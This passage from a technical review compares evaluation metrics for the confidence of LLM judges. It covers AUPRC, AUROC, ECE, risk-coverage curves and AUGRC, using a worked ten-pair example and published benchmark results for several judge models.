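where R_k and P_k are the recall and precision at the k-th threshold. Only a correct verdict increases recall, and here each one increases it by 1/7. Average precision is therefore the mean of the precisions in the seven rows marked "Right":

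(1.000 + 1.000 + 0.750 + 0.800 + 0.833 + 0.750 + 0.778) / 7 = 0.844.

Researchers can also treat wrong verdicts as the positive class and rank verdicts from least to most confident. Pair 10 comes first and is wrong, so precision is 1/1. The second error, pair 7, is fourth, with precision 2/4, and the last, pair 3, is eighth, with precision 3/8. The average is (1 + 0.5 + 0.375) / 3 = 0.625.

The first version, 0.844, measures how accurate the accepted verdicts are, averaged over levels of recall. The second, 0.625, measures what share of the verdicts human reviewers check are wrong, if they check the least confident ones first. A paper that reports an AUPRC needs to name the positive class, since the same ten verdicts give such different scores.

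### The baseline is the judge's accuracy

If confidence carries no information about correctness, the accepted verdicts are a random sample of all verdicts, and precision stays near the judge's accuracy at every threshold. AUPRC is then about equal to the share of positives. For the ten pairs, that share is 0.70 if correct verdicts are the positives and 0.30 if wrong verdicts are. A constant confidence gives exactly these values because every threshold accepts either all the verdicts or none.

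Random confidences with no equal values score higher on average, because a correct verdict ranked first by chance has a precision of 1. The effect is large for ten pairs, with expected scores of 0.764 and 0.450, but shrinks quickly as the sample grows. *Performance metrics in machine learning* (2026) reports an expected average precision of 0.512 for a random ranking of 200 cases, half of them positive. For 2,000 pairs and a judge with 77% accuracy, the excess is about 0.001.

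Badshah and colleagues report a clear example of the baseline from Skywork-Critic, a version of Llama-3.1-8B that its developers fine-tuned to choose between two responses. With verbalized confidence, its AUROC was 0.500 on all three datasets, and its AUPRC equaled its accuracy to three digits.

| Dataset | Accuracy | AUPRC, verbalized | AUPRC, predictive probability | AUROC, predictive probability |
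|---|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench | 0.771 | 0.771 | 0.886 | 0.706 |
| RewardBench | 0.885 | 0.885 | 0.970 | 0.816 |
| Chatbot Arena | 0.759 | 0.759 | 0.881 | 0.711 |

The ECEs of the verbalized scores were 0.271, 0.384 and 0.259, which match the accuracies minus 0.5 to within rounding. The recorded confidence was therefore probably 0.5 on every pair. Badshah and colleagues explain that the judge was trained only on the verdict token, so it doesn't produce meaningful numbers when asked for a confidence. The software may have filled in 0.5 when it found no number.

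Verbalized confidence on RewardBench has an AUPRC of 0.885 but is useless for ranking verdicts. Predictive probability on MT-Bench has almost the same AUPRC, 0.886, but ranks verdicts fairly well. On Chatbot Arena, predictive probability is also informative, though its AUPRC is slightly lower, at 0.881.

A ranking can even be worse than useless and still get a high score. If every wrong verdict ranked above every correct one, the AUPRC of a judge with accuracy a on a large sample would be

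1 + ((1 − a)/a) · ln(1 − a),

which is 0.72 at an accuracy of 0.885. The AUROC would be zero.

A simple correction is to report how much of the possible improvement over the baseline the confidence achieves:

gain = (AUPRC − a) / (1 − a).

The gain is 0 for a constant confidence and 1 for a perfect ranking. For Skywork-Critic's predictive probability, it is 0.50 on MT-Bench, 0.74 on RewardBench and 0.51 on Chatbot Arena. For the ten pairs, it is 0.48 for correct verdicts and 0.46 for wrong verdicts, whose baseline is 0.30. The expected score of a random ranking is a fairer baseline in samples this small, and using it lowers the gains to 0.34 and 0.32.

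*Routine laboratory trajectories* instead divides average precision by the share of positives. This works for rare events, but the ratio can't exceed 1/a, which is only 1.13 for a judge with 88.5% accuracy. Skywork-Critic's ratios are 1.15 on MT-Bench and 1.10 on RewardBench, so its ranking looks worse on RewardBench even though it is better there by both AUROC and gain.

### Recall is not coverage

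Recall is the share of correct verdicts that would be accepted, while coverage is the share of all verdicts that would be accepted. Badshah and colleagues equate the two when they describe AUPRC as the trade-off between "precision (correctness) and recall (coverage)". Users who want to know how much human work a judge will save need coverage.

The two are easy to convert. Suppose the user accepts k of n verdicts and t of these are correct. Precision is t/k, and recall is t/(na) because there are na correct verdicts in total. Solving the first equation for k and the second for t gives

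coverage = k/n = t / (n · precision) = recall × accuracy / precision.

At a threshold of 0.85, the ten-pair example has recall 4/7 = 0.571 and precision 0.80, so coverage is 0.571 × 0.70 / 0.80 = 0.50, which matches the five of ten verdicts the user accepts.

Recall is higher than coverage whenever the accepted verdicts are more accurate than the judge's verdicts overall, so mistaking recall for coverage makes a judge look more useful than it is. The difference is largest for weak judges. For a judge with 60% accuracy, a threshold with recall 0.50 and precision 0.90 has a coverage of only 0.33. For a judge with 95% accuracy, recall can exceed coverage by at most about 5%.

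The same formula gives the share of pairs to send to human review if wrong verdicts are the positive class and the error rate replaces accuracy. Reviewing the four least confident pairs finds two of the three errors, so recall is 0.667, precision is 0.50, and the share to review is 0.667 × 0.30 / 0.50 = 0.40.

### The dispute over class imbalance

Researchers often choose AUPRC because they expect it to be more informative than AUROC when one class is much larger than the other. The usual reason, given in *Evaluating Supervised Machine Learning Models* (2026), is that the false positive rate divides false positives by the number of negatives, so when negatives are very common, a low rate can still mean many false positives. *Thrifty wide-context models of B cell receptor somatic hypermutation*, a paper on predicting where antibody genes mutate, adds that many easy negatives can hide poor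 performance on the rare positives.

The class imbalance argument for AUPRC assumes that positives are rare, but correct verdicts are usually the majority. Suppose a judge is right on 1,900 of 2,000 pairs, and a threshold flags 60 of its 100 errors along with 95 correct verdicts. For someone looking for errors, the false positive rate is only 5%, yet just 39% of the flagged verdicts are wrong. The argument applies here, because the low false positive rate hides the low precision. For someone accepting the remaining verdicts, precision rises only from 95% to 97.8%, even though the threshold has removed most of the errors. Class imbalance can therefore be a reason to report AUPRC with wrong verdicts as the positive class, but not for the more common choice of correct verdicts.

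AUPRC can change with accuracy even when AUROC stays the same. If each correct verdict in the ten-pair example appears nine times and each wrong one once, accuracy rises from 0.70 to 0.955. AUROC stays at 0.667 because the share of correct verdicts above each error doesn't change. AUPRC rises from 0.844 to 0.978 for correct verdicts and falls from 0.625 to 0.388 for wrong ones. The gain for correct verdicts also rises, from 0.48 to 0.53, so subtracting the baseline doesn't fully remove the dependence on accuracy.

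McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, dispute the general claim that AUPRC is the better score for imbalanced data. They show that, apart from the share of positives, the scores differ in how they weight errors at different points in the ranking. Applied to a judge, with t as the confidence of a random correct verdict, their formulas are

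AUROC = 1 − E[FPR(t)],

AUPRC = 1 − (1 − a) · E[FPR(t) / coverage(t)],

where FPR(t) is the share of wrong verdicts with confidence above t. Dividing by coverage gives more weight to high thresholds, where coverage is low.

They then consider the smallest possible improvement to a ranking, which is to swap a wrong verdict with a correct one that has the next lower confidence. Every such swap raises AUROC by the same amount, but AUPRC rises more when the swap is near the top of the ranking. Two of these swaps are possible in the ten pairs.

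| Change | AUROC | AUPRC, correct verdicts | AUPRC, wrong verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.667 | 0.844 | 0.625 |
| Swap pairs 3 and 4 | 0.714 | 0.880 | 0.643 |
| Swap pairs 7 and 8 | 0.714 | 0.860 | 0.681 |

AUPRC for correct verdicts is higher after the swap at the top of the ranking, and AUPRC for wrong verdicts is higher after the one lower down. Class imbalance does not cause either difference.

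McDermott and colleagues recommend AUROC for comparing models when their eventual use is unknown, and AUPRC when false positives are especially harmful and only the top of the ranking matters. A user who accepts a small set of very confident verdicts to train another model is close to the second case. A user who accepts 90% of verdicts and sends the rest to reviewers needs a good ranking near the bottom, but AUPRC for correct verdicts gives little weight to that part.

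Researchers sometimes disagree about which part of the ranking matters. *Wolff-Parkinson-White Detection at 471:1 Class Imbalance* (2026) uses average precision as its main score for detecting a heart condition, on the grounds that a screening tool operates at the top of the list. McDermott and colleagues recommend AUROC for early screening because the cases a screening tool misses are further down the list.

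They also searched more than 1.5 million papers and found 424 that claimed AUPRC was better under class imbalance. Of these, 167 cited no source, and another 135 cited only papers that don't make the claim. Some recent work, such as *Development and evaluation of CADe systems in low-prevalence setting* (2026), follows them in treating neither score as generally preferable.

They also object to AUPRC on grounds of fairness between groups. They prove that if the scores for one group are calibrated and positives in that group become rare enough, the swap that raises AUPRC most will be within the other group. In one simulation with positive rates of 5% and 1%, repeatedly choosing changes that raised AUPRC made the ranking worse within the group with the 1% rate. Results on real datasets were mixed when the groups had similar rates.

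For judges, the groups might be easy chat questions and hard reasoning questions. A judge's accuracy on the two rarely differs by a factor of five, so the effect on AUPRC for correct verdicts is probably small. But its error rates can differ by that much, for instance 5% on chat and 40% on reasoning. Choosing a confidence signal by its AUPRC for wrong verdicts could then favor one that ranks reasoning verdicts well but chat verdicts poorly.

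### Risk-coverage curves

A risk-coverage curve avoids the confusion between recall and coverage by putting coverage on the horizontal axis. The vertical axis shows selective risk, the error rate among accepted verdicts, which equals one minus precision. The area under this curve (AURC) is better when lower. *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction* (2026) computes it as the average of the selective risks after accepting one verdict, two verdicts, and so on up to all verdicts.

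In the ten-pair example, the risks are 0, 0, 0.333, 0.250, 0.200, 0.167, 0.286, 0.250, 0.222 and 0.300, so AURC, their mean, is 0.201. Precision averaged over all ten levels of coverage is therefore 0.799. Average precision is higher, at 0.844, because it leaves out the three rows where a wrong verdict lowers precision.

*When should we trust the annotation?* (2026) notes that a random order gives an AURC equal to the overall error rate, so the baseline here is 0.30. The best possible AURC is 0.065, with all three errors ranked last. It can't be zero because the judge's errors are included once every verdict is accepted.

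*A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* (Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues, 2022) recommended AURC as the main score for comparing confidence signals. A signal that changes the model's predictions can raise its AUROC by adding easily detected errors, but AURC includes accuracy, so those errors count against the signal.

Two years later, three of the same researchers helped write a critique of AURC. Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems*, argue that it gives too much weight to confident errors. An error at rank r is among the accepted verdicts at every later step, and its share of the selective risk at step k is 1/k. Its total contribution to AURC is

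(1/n) · (1/r + 1/(r + 1) + … + 1/n).

The early terms are the largest, because one error among a few accepted verdicts produces a high error rate. Pair 3 contributes 0.143 of the 0.201, pair 7 contributes 0.048, and pair 10 contributes 0.010. With 2,000 pairs, an error in the most confident verdict counts about 12 times as much as one in the middle of the ranking. *Revisiting Reweighted Risk for Calibration* (2025) gives an error's weight in an infinitely large sample as −ln(1 − G), where G is the share of verdicts with lower confidence, so the weight grows without limit as G approaches 1.

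Traub and colleagues accept selective risk as a measure of performance at one chosen threshold, but they object to averaging it over thresholds. They replace it with the generalized risk, the share of all verdicts that are both accepted and wrong. If a user accepts 5 of 10 verdicts and one is wrong, the selective risk is 0.20 and the generalized risk is 0.10. The area under the new curve, AUGRC, gives each error a weight that falls in a straight line from the top of the ranking to the bottom, so an error at the top counts only twice as much as one in the middle. It has a simple formula:

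AUGRC = (1 − AUROC) · a(1 − a) + ½(1 − a)².

For the ten pairs, the AUGRC is 0.333 × 0.21 + 0.045 = 0.115. Averaged over all levels of coverage, the user would accept a wrong verdict on 11.5% of the pairs. Traub and colleagues also interpret AUGRC as the probability that, of two randomly drawn verdicts, either both are wrong or only one is wrong and it has the higher confidence. That probability is twice the AUGRC, or 0.23 for the ten pairs.

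Improving accuracy or AUROC while keeping the other fixed normally lowers AUGRC, but it can raise AURC. Traub and colleagues compared two confidence methods for image classifiers on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs. One method had better accuracy and AUROC but worse AURC, because of a few confident errors on images that were ambiguous or mislabeled. Replacing AURC with AUGRC changed the top three of 13 methods on five of six image datasets.

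Label noise is a serious concern for judges too. One unusual vote can make a confident verdict count as wrong, and both AURC and AUPRC for correct verdicts would penalize that verdict heavily. AUGRC gives errors among the most confident verdicts less weight, but this is a drawback for a user who accepts only the most confident 10%.

AUGRC also adds nothing to a comparison of two signals on the same verdicts. *One Score, Two Decisions* (2026) points out that, with accuracy fixed, AUGRC depends only on AUROC, so the two scores always rank the signals in the same order. AUGRC is more useful when a signal changes the verdicts. For Skywork-Critic on RewardBench, bidirectional preference entropy has a lower AUROC than predictive probability (0.795 against 0.816) but higher accuracy (0.904 against 0.885). Its AUGRC is better (0.022 against 0.025, where lower is better) because the gain in accuracy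 outweighs the slightly worse ranking.

Comparing signals this way takes more human labels than comparing accuracy. If two judges give the same verdict on a pair, its label can't affect which judge is more accurate, but it can affect which has the lower AUGRC if they rank the pair differently. Kuboyama (2026), in *How Many Labels Does Model Choice Need?*, measured the number of labels needed in 108 comparisons on nine datasets. Labeling only the cases where the models disagreed was always enough to tell which was more accurate, but never enough to tell which had the lower AUGRC. Comparing AUGRC would have taken 56% to 57% of the labels on average, even for someone who knew in advance which ones would be most useful.

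### Why software packages disagree

AUPRC also depends on how the software connects the points on the curve. *Commonly used software tools produce conflicting and overly-optimistic AUPRC values* describes four methods. Average precision uses steps, and some packages draw straight lines. The other two methods calculate the expected precision between points if verdicts with equal confidence came in random order, one at a limited number of extra points and the other as a continuous curve. At each recall, *Local data augmentation for imbalanced binary classification* (2026) instead uses the best precision at any threshold with at least that recall.

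The table applies these rules to the ten pairs, counting correct verdicts as positives. It uses the original confidences first, then the same confidences rounded down to one decimal place.

| Rule | Original confidences | Rounded down |
|---|---|---|
| Steps (average precision) | 0.844 | 0.743 |
| Straight lines, starting from precision 1 | 0.828 | 0.769 |
| Expected precision, continuous curve | 0.829 | 0.725 |
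| Best precision at this recall or higher | 0.865 | 0.790 |

Connecting the precision-recall points with straight lines gives a lower score than using steps for the original confidences, but a higher one after rounding. Rounding gives pairs 1 to 3 the same confidence of 0.9, so the first threshold accepts all three, with a precision of 0.667. The straight line to this point starts at a precision of 1, which no threshold achieves.

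In the extreme case of a constant confidence, the precision-recall curve has only one real point, at recall 1 and precision a. Drawing a straight line to it from precision 1 at recall 0 gives an AUPRC of (1 + a)/2. Skywork-Critic's useless verbalized confidence on MT-Bench would then score 0.886, the same as its predictive probability, instead of 0.771. The published 0.771 shows that Badshah and colleagues didn't draw the line this way.

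The differences can be just as large on real data. In *Commonly used software tools*, ten packages gave six different AUPRCs, from 0.416 to 0.684, for one classifier that only sorted cells into two groups. In a contest to predict a complication of pregnancy, the same team ranked first of 13 under some calculations and last under others. A judge's confidence also takes few distinct values when it is verbalized or based on five votes, so its AUPRC can vary in the same way. Papers need to name the calculation rule and the software version as well as the package, because scikit-learn, a popular Python library, can calculate the area with either steps or straight lines.

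Risk-coverage scores need a rule for equal confidences too. *ShiftGuard* (2026) calculates AURC from the expected risk if verdicts with equal confidence came in random order, so file order doesn't affect the score. Kuboyama does the same for AUGRC and connects the points with straight lines, which is harmless here because generalized risk starts at zero when the user accepts nothing. Averaging the generalized risk after each accepted verdict instead adds the error rate divided by 2n, where n is the number of pairs. This raises the result for the ten pairs from 0.115 to 0.130, but with 2,000 pairs and a 20% error rate it adds only 0.00005. Signals that share verdicts get the same addition, so it can change a ranking only when accuracies differ.

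## What the three scores show for real judges

Jung and colleagues tested three judges in 2024. Those judges are now old, but later studies copied the protocol, and the results show how much the scores depend on the confidence signal.

### The 2024 results

These are the AlpacaEval scores for three confidence signals.

| Judge | Signal | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC | AUPRC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-turbo | Predictive probability | 0.724 | 0.217 | 0.642 | 0.852 |
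| GPT-4-turbo | Verbalized confidence | 0.724 | 0.215 | 0.550 | 0.774 |
| GPT-4-turbo | Simulated Annotators | 0.734 | 0.095 | 0.723 | 0.877 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | Predictive probability | 0.644 | 0.293 | 0.581 | 0.691 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | Verbalized confidence | 0.644 | 0.306 | 0.505 | 0.595 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | Simulated Annotators | 0.694 | 0.058 | 0.632 | 0.793 |
| Mistral-7B | Predictive probability | 0.618 | 0.374 | 0.457 | 0.579 |
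| Mistral-7B | Verbalized confidence | 0.618 | 0.414 | 0.490 | 0.627 |
| Mistral-7B | Simulated Annotators | 0.684 | 0.075 | 0.632 | 0.772 |

Mistral-7B's predictive probability is the most extreme case of overconfidence. Confidence can't exceed 1, so at an accuracy of 0.618, overconfidence alone can't raise ECE above 0.382. Its ECE was 0.374, so the judge probably assigned a probability close to 1 to nearly every verdict. The ECE of its verbalized confidence, 0.414, is above that limit, so some of the stated confidences must have been too low.

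Mistral-7B's predictive probability also ranked verdicts worse than chance, with an AUROC of 0.457. The AUPRC was 0.579, below the judge's accuracy, so a user who accepted only the more confident verdicts would have had a higher error rate, averaged over levels of recall, than one who accepted them all.

GPT-3.5-turbo's verbalized confidence has an AUROC of 0.505, about what random confidences would give, but its AUPRC is 0.05 below its accuracy. AUPRC gives more weight to the top of the ranking, so the gap probably means that the most confident verdicts were wrong more often than average, while better ranking among the less confident ones kept AUROC near 0.5.

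Simulated Annotators had the best scores for every judge on both TL;DR and AlpacaEval. It reduced GPT-4-turbo's ECE on TL;DR from 0.196 to 0.039 and raised its AUROC from 0.731 to 0.755. It also changed some verdicts, which raised Mistral-7B's accuracy on AlpacaEval by 6.6 points. That increase could explain about 0.07 of the 0.30 fall in Mistral-7B's ECE.

It is less clear that the improvement came from imitating annotators. As a control, Jung and colleagues kept the example pairs in the prompt but assigned their labels at random. With GPT-4-turbo on AlpacaEval, the control had an ECE of 0.113 and an AUROC of 0.705, about 80% of the full method's improvement on both scores. On TL;DR, it achieved three quarters of the improvement in ECE but almost none of the improvement in AUROC. Averaging over several prompts may therefore be enough to reduce overconfidence, even when the examples contain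 no information about anyone's preferences.

The improvement in ranking was also much smaller in a later study by Jin and colleagues, which compared Simulated Annotators with predictive probability for Mistral-7B, Llama3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B. On AlpacaEval, Chatbot Arena and TL;DR, Simulated Annotators raised AUROC by at most 0.02, and it slightly lowered AUROC for the two larger judges on Chatbot Arena. The gain was large only on HH-RLHF, a set of preferences about helpful and harmless replies, where it was 0.07 to 0.10. The two studies' results differ most for Mistral-7B on AlpacaEval, where AUROC rose by 0.175 in the first and by 0.002 in the second. Different prompts or samples of pairs might explain this, but gains as large as those of 2024 should not be expected from a new judge.

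There is better evidence that the method's confidence reflects disagreement among people. Jung and colleagues collected three to five new labels for each of 600 Chatbot Arena pairs. With a 90% target, an average of 90.2% of annotators sided with the majority on pairs their cascade accepted, compared with 81.5% on pairs it rejected. The accepted and rejected pairs did not differ significantly in the relative length of the two responses or in how many words the responses shared.

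### Low ECE from a signal that can't rank verdicts

Badshah and colleagues tested four open judges on three main benchmarks. In the table, "Token" is predictive probability, "Stated" is verbalized confidence and "Both orders" is bidirectional preference entropy.

| Judge | Benchmark | ECE: Token | ECE: Stated | ECE: Both orders | AUROC: Token | AUROC: Stated | AUROC: Both orders |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
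| Qwen2.5-7B | MT-Bench | 0.239 | 0.146 | 0.143 | 0.658 | 0.497 | 0.685 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | RewardBench | 0.210 | 0.128 | 0.104 | 0.727 | 0.496 | 0.744 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Chatbot Arena | 0.218 | 0.129 | 0.138 | 0.709 | 0.477 | 0.711 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | MT-Bench | 0.234 | 0.114 | 0.174 | 0.704 | 0.450 | 0.777 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | RewardBench | 0.140 | 0.090 | 0.103 | 0.739 | 0.502 | 0.809 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | Chatbot Arena | 0.207 | 0.114 | 0.169 | 0.697 | 0.476 | 0.744 |
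| Qwen2.5-32B | MT-Bench | 0.198 | 0.189 | 0.172 | 0.706 | 0.457 | 0.729 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | RewardBench | 0.107 | 0.213 | 0.071 | 0.799 | 0.477 | 0.822 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | Chatbot Arena | 0.201 | 0.201 | 0.151 | 0.732 | 0.483 | 0.742 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | MT-Bench | 0.185 | 0.096 | 0.145 | 0.741 | 0.484 | 0.744 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | RewardBench | 0.092 | 0.059 | 0.062 | 0.752 | 0.485 | 0.761 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | Chatbot Arena | 0.138 | 0.073 | 0.112 | 0.735 | 0.472 | 0.736 |

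Verbalized confidence has the lowest ECE in 7 of the 12 rows, yet its AUROC is between 0.450 and 0.502 in all of them. A signal can have a low ECE by staying close to the judge's accuracy, even if it is unrelated to which verdicts are right. Llama-3.1-70B, for example, was right on 75.5% of the MT-Bench pairs, and its verbalized confidence had an ECE of 0.096. The gap between mean confidence and accuracy can't exceed the ECE, so its mean stated confidence must have been between 0.66 and 0.85. Its token probabilities were further from its accuracy, averaging about 0.94 if they were too high in every bin, but they were higher on right verdicts than on wrong ones.

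Judged by ECE alone, verbalized confidence is the best choice for Llama-3.1-70B on all three benchmarks. But on MT-Bench, about a quarter of the verdicts it accepts are wrong at any threshold. Predictive probability has almost twice the ECE on that benchmark, but a tuned threshold reduced the error rate among its accepted verdicts to about 10%.

AUPRC alone would not have revealed the problem either. For Qwen2.5-32B on RewardBench, verbalized confidence has a high AUPRC of 0.896, but this is only 0.015 above the judge's accuracy of 0.881. In all 12 rows, the AUPRC of verbalized confidence is within 0.016 of accuracy.

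Bidirectional preference entropy has a lower ECE than predictive probability in all 12 rows but a lower ECE than verbalized confidence in only 5, although Badshah and colleagues write that it beats both in most configurations. AUROC is a better argument for their signal, which scores highest in every row, but its advantage over predictive probability ranges from 0.073 for Qwen2.5-14B on MT-Bench down to 0.001 for Llama-3.1-70B on Chatbot Arena.

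Verbalized confidence doesn't always rank answers this badly. Jin and colleagues measured an AUROC of 0.650 for Mistral-7B's verbalized confidence on Chatbot Arena, close to the 0.665 of its predictive probability. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* reports an average AUROC of 0.702 for the verbalized confidence of five open models, which answered questions instead of judging pairs. The prompt, the judge and the task could all contribute to the difference.

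ECE also depends on the benchmark's difficulty. Radharapu and colleagues tested eight judges on JudgeBench and the easier RewardBench, and the ECE of verbalized confidence was lower on RewardBench for all eight. For one judge, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model fine-tuned for judging, it was 0.263 on JudgeBench and 0.007 on RewardBench. Radharapu and colleagues attribute the difference to accuracy, because a judge that is always very confident looks well calibrated when it is nearly always right.

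The paper's probe of the judge's activations gives more cautious confidences. Its ECE was lower than that of verbalized confidence for all eight judges on JudgeBench, but higher for all eight on RewardBench.

### Do better scores mean more usable verdicts?

In practice, users need to know how many verdicts they can accept at a tolerable error rate. Badshah and colleagues measured this with SCOPE, their method for fitting a threshold. The table gives the MT-Bench results with bidirectional preference entropy as the signal.

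| Judge | Accuracy | AUROC | AUPRC | Coverage at 10% error | Coverage at about 5.6% error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.738 | 0.685 | 0.855 | 24.6% | 5.9% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.766 | 0.777 | 0.932 | 50.4% | 46.7% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.784 | 0.729 | 0.908 | 50.2% | 23.0% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.767 | 0.744 | 0.894 | 54.3% | 14.7% |

Qwen2.5-14B and Llama-3.1-70B are equally accurate, and Qwen2.5-14B has the better AUROC and AUPRC. But at a 10% error rate, Llama-3.1-70B covers more pairs.

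The last column helps to explain why. It comes from an experiment in which Badshah and colleagues flipped 5% of the labels used to fit the threshold. If a share e of the accepted verdicts is really wrong, flipping a share ε of the labels at random makes the error rate look like

e(1 − ε) + (1 − e)ε = e + ε(1 − 2e).

With ε = 0.05, the apparent rate reaches 10% when e is about 0.056, so fitting a 10% threshold to the noisy labels is roughly equivalent to fitting a 5.6% threshold to clean ones. The measured error rate was 5.3% for both judges.

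At this stricter level, Qwen2.5-14B still covers 46.7% of pairs and Llama-3.1-70B only 14.7%. Qwen2.5-14B makes very few errors among its most confident verdicts, then many errors close together. Between its two coverage levels, roughly two thirds of the extra verdicts are wrong. For Llama-3.1-70B, the figure is about 12%, so its errors are spread more evenly. (These are estimates, because the published figures are averages over random splits of the data.)

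AUPRC averages precision over all levels of recall, so Qwen2.5-14B's long run of correct verdicts raises its score. Coverage at 10% error depends only on the last point at which the error rate is still within 10%, and Llama-3.1-70B reaches that point slightly later. The 3.9-point difference is also small for someone who fits a threshold only once. With Skywork-Critic as the judge, coverage on MT-Bench had a standard deviation of 6.4 points across splits.

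AUPRC was a better guide to coverage at the stricter error limit. At about 5.6% error, ranking the four judges by coverage gives the same order as ranking them by AUPRC on all three benchmarks, except that two judges tie on AUPRC on Chatbot Arena. At 10% error, the coverage order matches accuracy on RewardBench and Chatbot Arena, but matches neither accuracy nor AUPRC on MT-Bench. Four judges are too few to establish a rule, but the pattern makes sense. Under a strict limit, only the pairs ranked highest by confidence are kept, while a judge whose accuracy is already close to the target has to reject very few pairs. For example, Qwen2.5-32B is 89.4% accurate on RewardBench and covers 98.3% of the pairs there at 10% error.

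### Using a threshold on a different benchmark

None of these scores shows whether a threshold will work on other data. Badshah and colleagues fitted thresholds for a 10% error rate on one benchmark and applied them to another. These are the resulting error rates.

| Fitted on | Applied to | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-14B | Qwen2.5-32B | Llama-3.1-70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | MT-Bench | 15.7% | 18.3% | 19.3% | 18.9% |
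| RewardBench | Chatbot Arena | 14.9% | 18.7% | 20.3% | 17.1% |
| Chatbot Arena | MT-Bench | 12.2% | 10.3% | 10.7% | 9.9% |
| MT-Bench | Chatbot Arena | 7.9% | 9.1% | 9.0% | 9.9% |
| Chatbot Arena | RewardBench | 6.7% | 4.3% | 3.8% | 5.3% |
| MT-Bench | RewardBench | 4.9% | 3.9% | 3.5% | 5.3% |

Thresholds fitted on RewardBench, the easiest of the three benchmarks, allow up to twice the intended error rate on the other two. Badshah and colleagues write that thresholds transfer between MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena, but those fitted on Chatbot Arena gave error rates above 10% on MT-Bench for three of the four judges, though only slightly above for two of them. Moving a threshold from a harder benchmark to an easier one is safe but reduces coverage unnecessarily. Qwen2.5-14B covers 89.1% of RewardBench with a threshold fitted there and 58.5% with one fitted on MT-Bench.

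The judges' confidence barely changes on the harder MT-Bench pairs. With a confidence threshold taken from RewardBench, Qwen2.5-7B accepts 59.0% of RewardBench pairs and 59.6% of MT-Bench pairs, although its accuracy is 7 points lower on MT-Bench. The other three judges also accept nearly the same share of both, while their accuracy falls by about 11 points. This mismatch shows up to some extent in ECE, which is 0.04 to 0.10 higher on MT-Bench for all four judges.

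A smaller change in the data may do less harm. Jung and colleagues split Chatbot Arena so that different models wrote the responses in the fitting and test sets. For targets from 70% to 90%, their cascade still met the target in at least 90% of random splits, as designed. With an 85% target, coverage was 55.4%, compared with 63.2% without the change of models.

### Fourteen judges on JudgeBench

*Overconfidence in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Tian, Han and colleagues, 2026) tests 14 judges, including GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and DeepSeek-R1, on JudgeBench. It reports ECE and several other calibration scores, but not AUROC.

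| Judge | Accuracy | ECE, verbalized |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | 77.4% | 0.118 |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | 76.9% | 0.121 |
| o3-mini | 74.3% | 0.160 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 64.3% | 0.180 |
| GPT-4.1 | 63.1% | 0.264 |
| GPT-4o | 49.7% | 0.393 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 42.0% | 0.474 |
| Mistral-Nemo | 20.3% | 0.742 |

Most of the variation in ECE between judges reflects differences in accuracy. If a judge is overconfident in every bin, its mean confidence is its accuracy plus its ECE. For 13 of the 14 judges, this sum is between 0.82 and 0.95, although their accuracies range from 20% to 77%. The judges seem to have stated similar confidence however often they were right. Without AUROC, we can't tell which judges were less confident when they were wrong.

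Accuracies as low as 20% are strange for a choice between two responses, where guessing would be right about half the time. Tian and colleagues don't explain these accuracies. Counting unreadable replies as wrong could produce them, and would also raise ECE.

They propose a new metric, the TH-Score, because ECE gives no special weight to the very confident verdicts that users are most likely to accept. It uses only verdicts with a confidence within ε of 0 or 1, where ε is 0.1 by default:

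TH-Score = (e^(accuracy − 0.5) − 1) × percentage.

The base of the natural logarithm is e, accuracy is the share of qualifying verdicts that are correct, and percentage is the share of all verdicts that qualify. If 40% of verdicts qualify and 80% of those are correct, the score is (e^0.3 − 1) × 40 = 14.0.

The TH-Score is closer to practical use than ECE because it combines accuracy and coverage at a particular threshold, but the relative weight it gives them is arbitrary. A judge that is very confident on 20% of pairs and always right about them scores 13.0, while one that is very confident on 60% and right about three quarters of them scores 17.0. A user who tolerates an error rate of up to 10% could use only the first judge. Correct verdicts with a confidence near 0 also raise the score, even though they are badly underconfident.

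The published TH-Scores are about half of what the formula gives, which doesn't affect the ranking. A more serious problem is that one table gives Qwen3-235B a score of 17.52 and DeepSeek-R1 14.59, while another has the two scores swapped, so it isn't clear which judge did best.

Papers also report different sizes for JudgeBench. Tian and colleagues describe it as 350 pairs, and Radharapu and colleagues use 620. Badshah and colleagues report 2,000 non-tied instances from it, which is hard to reconcile with either figure. If they had only 620 distinct pairs, the standard errors of their JudgeBench scores would be about 1.8 times as large as with 2,000 distinct pairs. Their MT-Bench sample may also contain repeated comparisons, because *A CaLLM Judge is a Better Judge* counts 709 comparisons in that benchmark, some of them labeled by several experts. The 2,000 instances may be individual votes,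 in which case votes on the same comparison could appear in both the data used to fit a threshold and the data used to test it.

JudgeBench is a difficult test for selective evaluation. At a 10% error limit, SCOPE covered only 2.3% of JudgeBench pairs with Qwen2.5-7B as the judge and 11.4% with Qwen2.5-14B.

### Newer judges

Evidence about judges from 2026 is more scattered, and much of it lacks one or more of the three scores. *A CaLLM Judge is a Better Judge* tested Muse-Glimmer-30B, an open model from Meta, which stated the probability that people would prefer the first response. The paper reports 14 checks of the judge's calibration, covering position, length and model-family bias on up to five datasets. About nine showed strong evidence of miscalibration. The paper's correction reduced this to two and raised accuracy by an average of 4.6 points, so the judge's stated probabilities had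 left out information available from the responses.

Some researchers still choose a judge by accuracy alone, measured on very few pairs. *Towards Spec Learning* (2026) compared GPT-5.5 with GLM-5.1 on four datasets and rejected GPT-5.5 because it was right on only 10 of 20 math pairs, while GLM-5.1 was right on 14. That four-pair difference could easily be due to chance, and each judge was right on 82 of the 120 pairs overall.

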